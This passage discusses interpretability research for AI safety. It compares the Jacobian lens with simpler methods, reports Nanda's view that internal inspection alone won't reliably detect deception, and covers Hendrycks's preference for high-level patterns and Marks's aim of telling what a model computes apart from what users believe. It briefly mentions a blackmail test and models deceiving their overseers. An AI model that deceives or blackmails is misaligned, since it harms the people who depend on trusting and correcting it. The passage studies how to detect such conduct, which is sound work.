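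The Jacobian lens has not yet undergone a strict comparison of this sort. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that an older, simpler method, which applies the model's final word-scoring weights directly to earlier layers, reveals much of the same structure, though less reliably. Nanda would presumably want to know how many of the safety findings the simpler method could reproduce.

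He has also argued that looking inside will not reliably find deception by itself and should be one safeguard among several. The evidence supports him, since each internal tool has blind spots. Behavioural tests have different blind spots, so using both can catch more than using either alone. In the blackmail test, the internal signal gave a reason to doubt the good behaviour, but it took a further behavioural test to find out whether the doubt mattered.

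Hendrycks would rather study high-level patterns than individual parts, and these results only partly support that preference. The difference between average activations is one such pattern, and in *AxBench* it was the best detector but a weak way to steer the model.

Marks looks for success on a narrower kind of problem, where no labelled data can separate a good mechanism from a bad one. A model that answers questions might report what it has computed to be correct, or what its human user would believe to be correct. When the user can check the answers, a tester can find examples where these differ. When the questions are too hard for any person to check, nobody can label which kind of answer the model gave, so nobody can directly train or score a behavioural test or an ordinary probe on those questions.

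Marks's demonstration concerned a much easier problem. A classifier of short biographies relied on gender, and his team used dictionary items to remove that influence without examples that isolated it. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often, since developers willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could instead put it into making better data. That reply is reasonable for gender in biographies, but it is much weaker for questions that no person can answer, because more effort wouldn't supply the missing labels.
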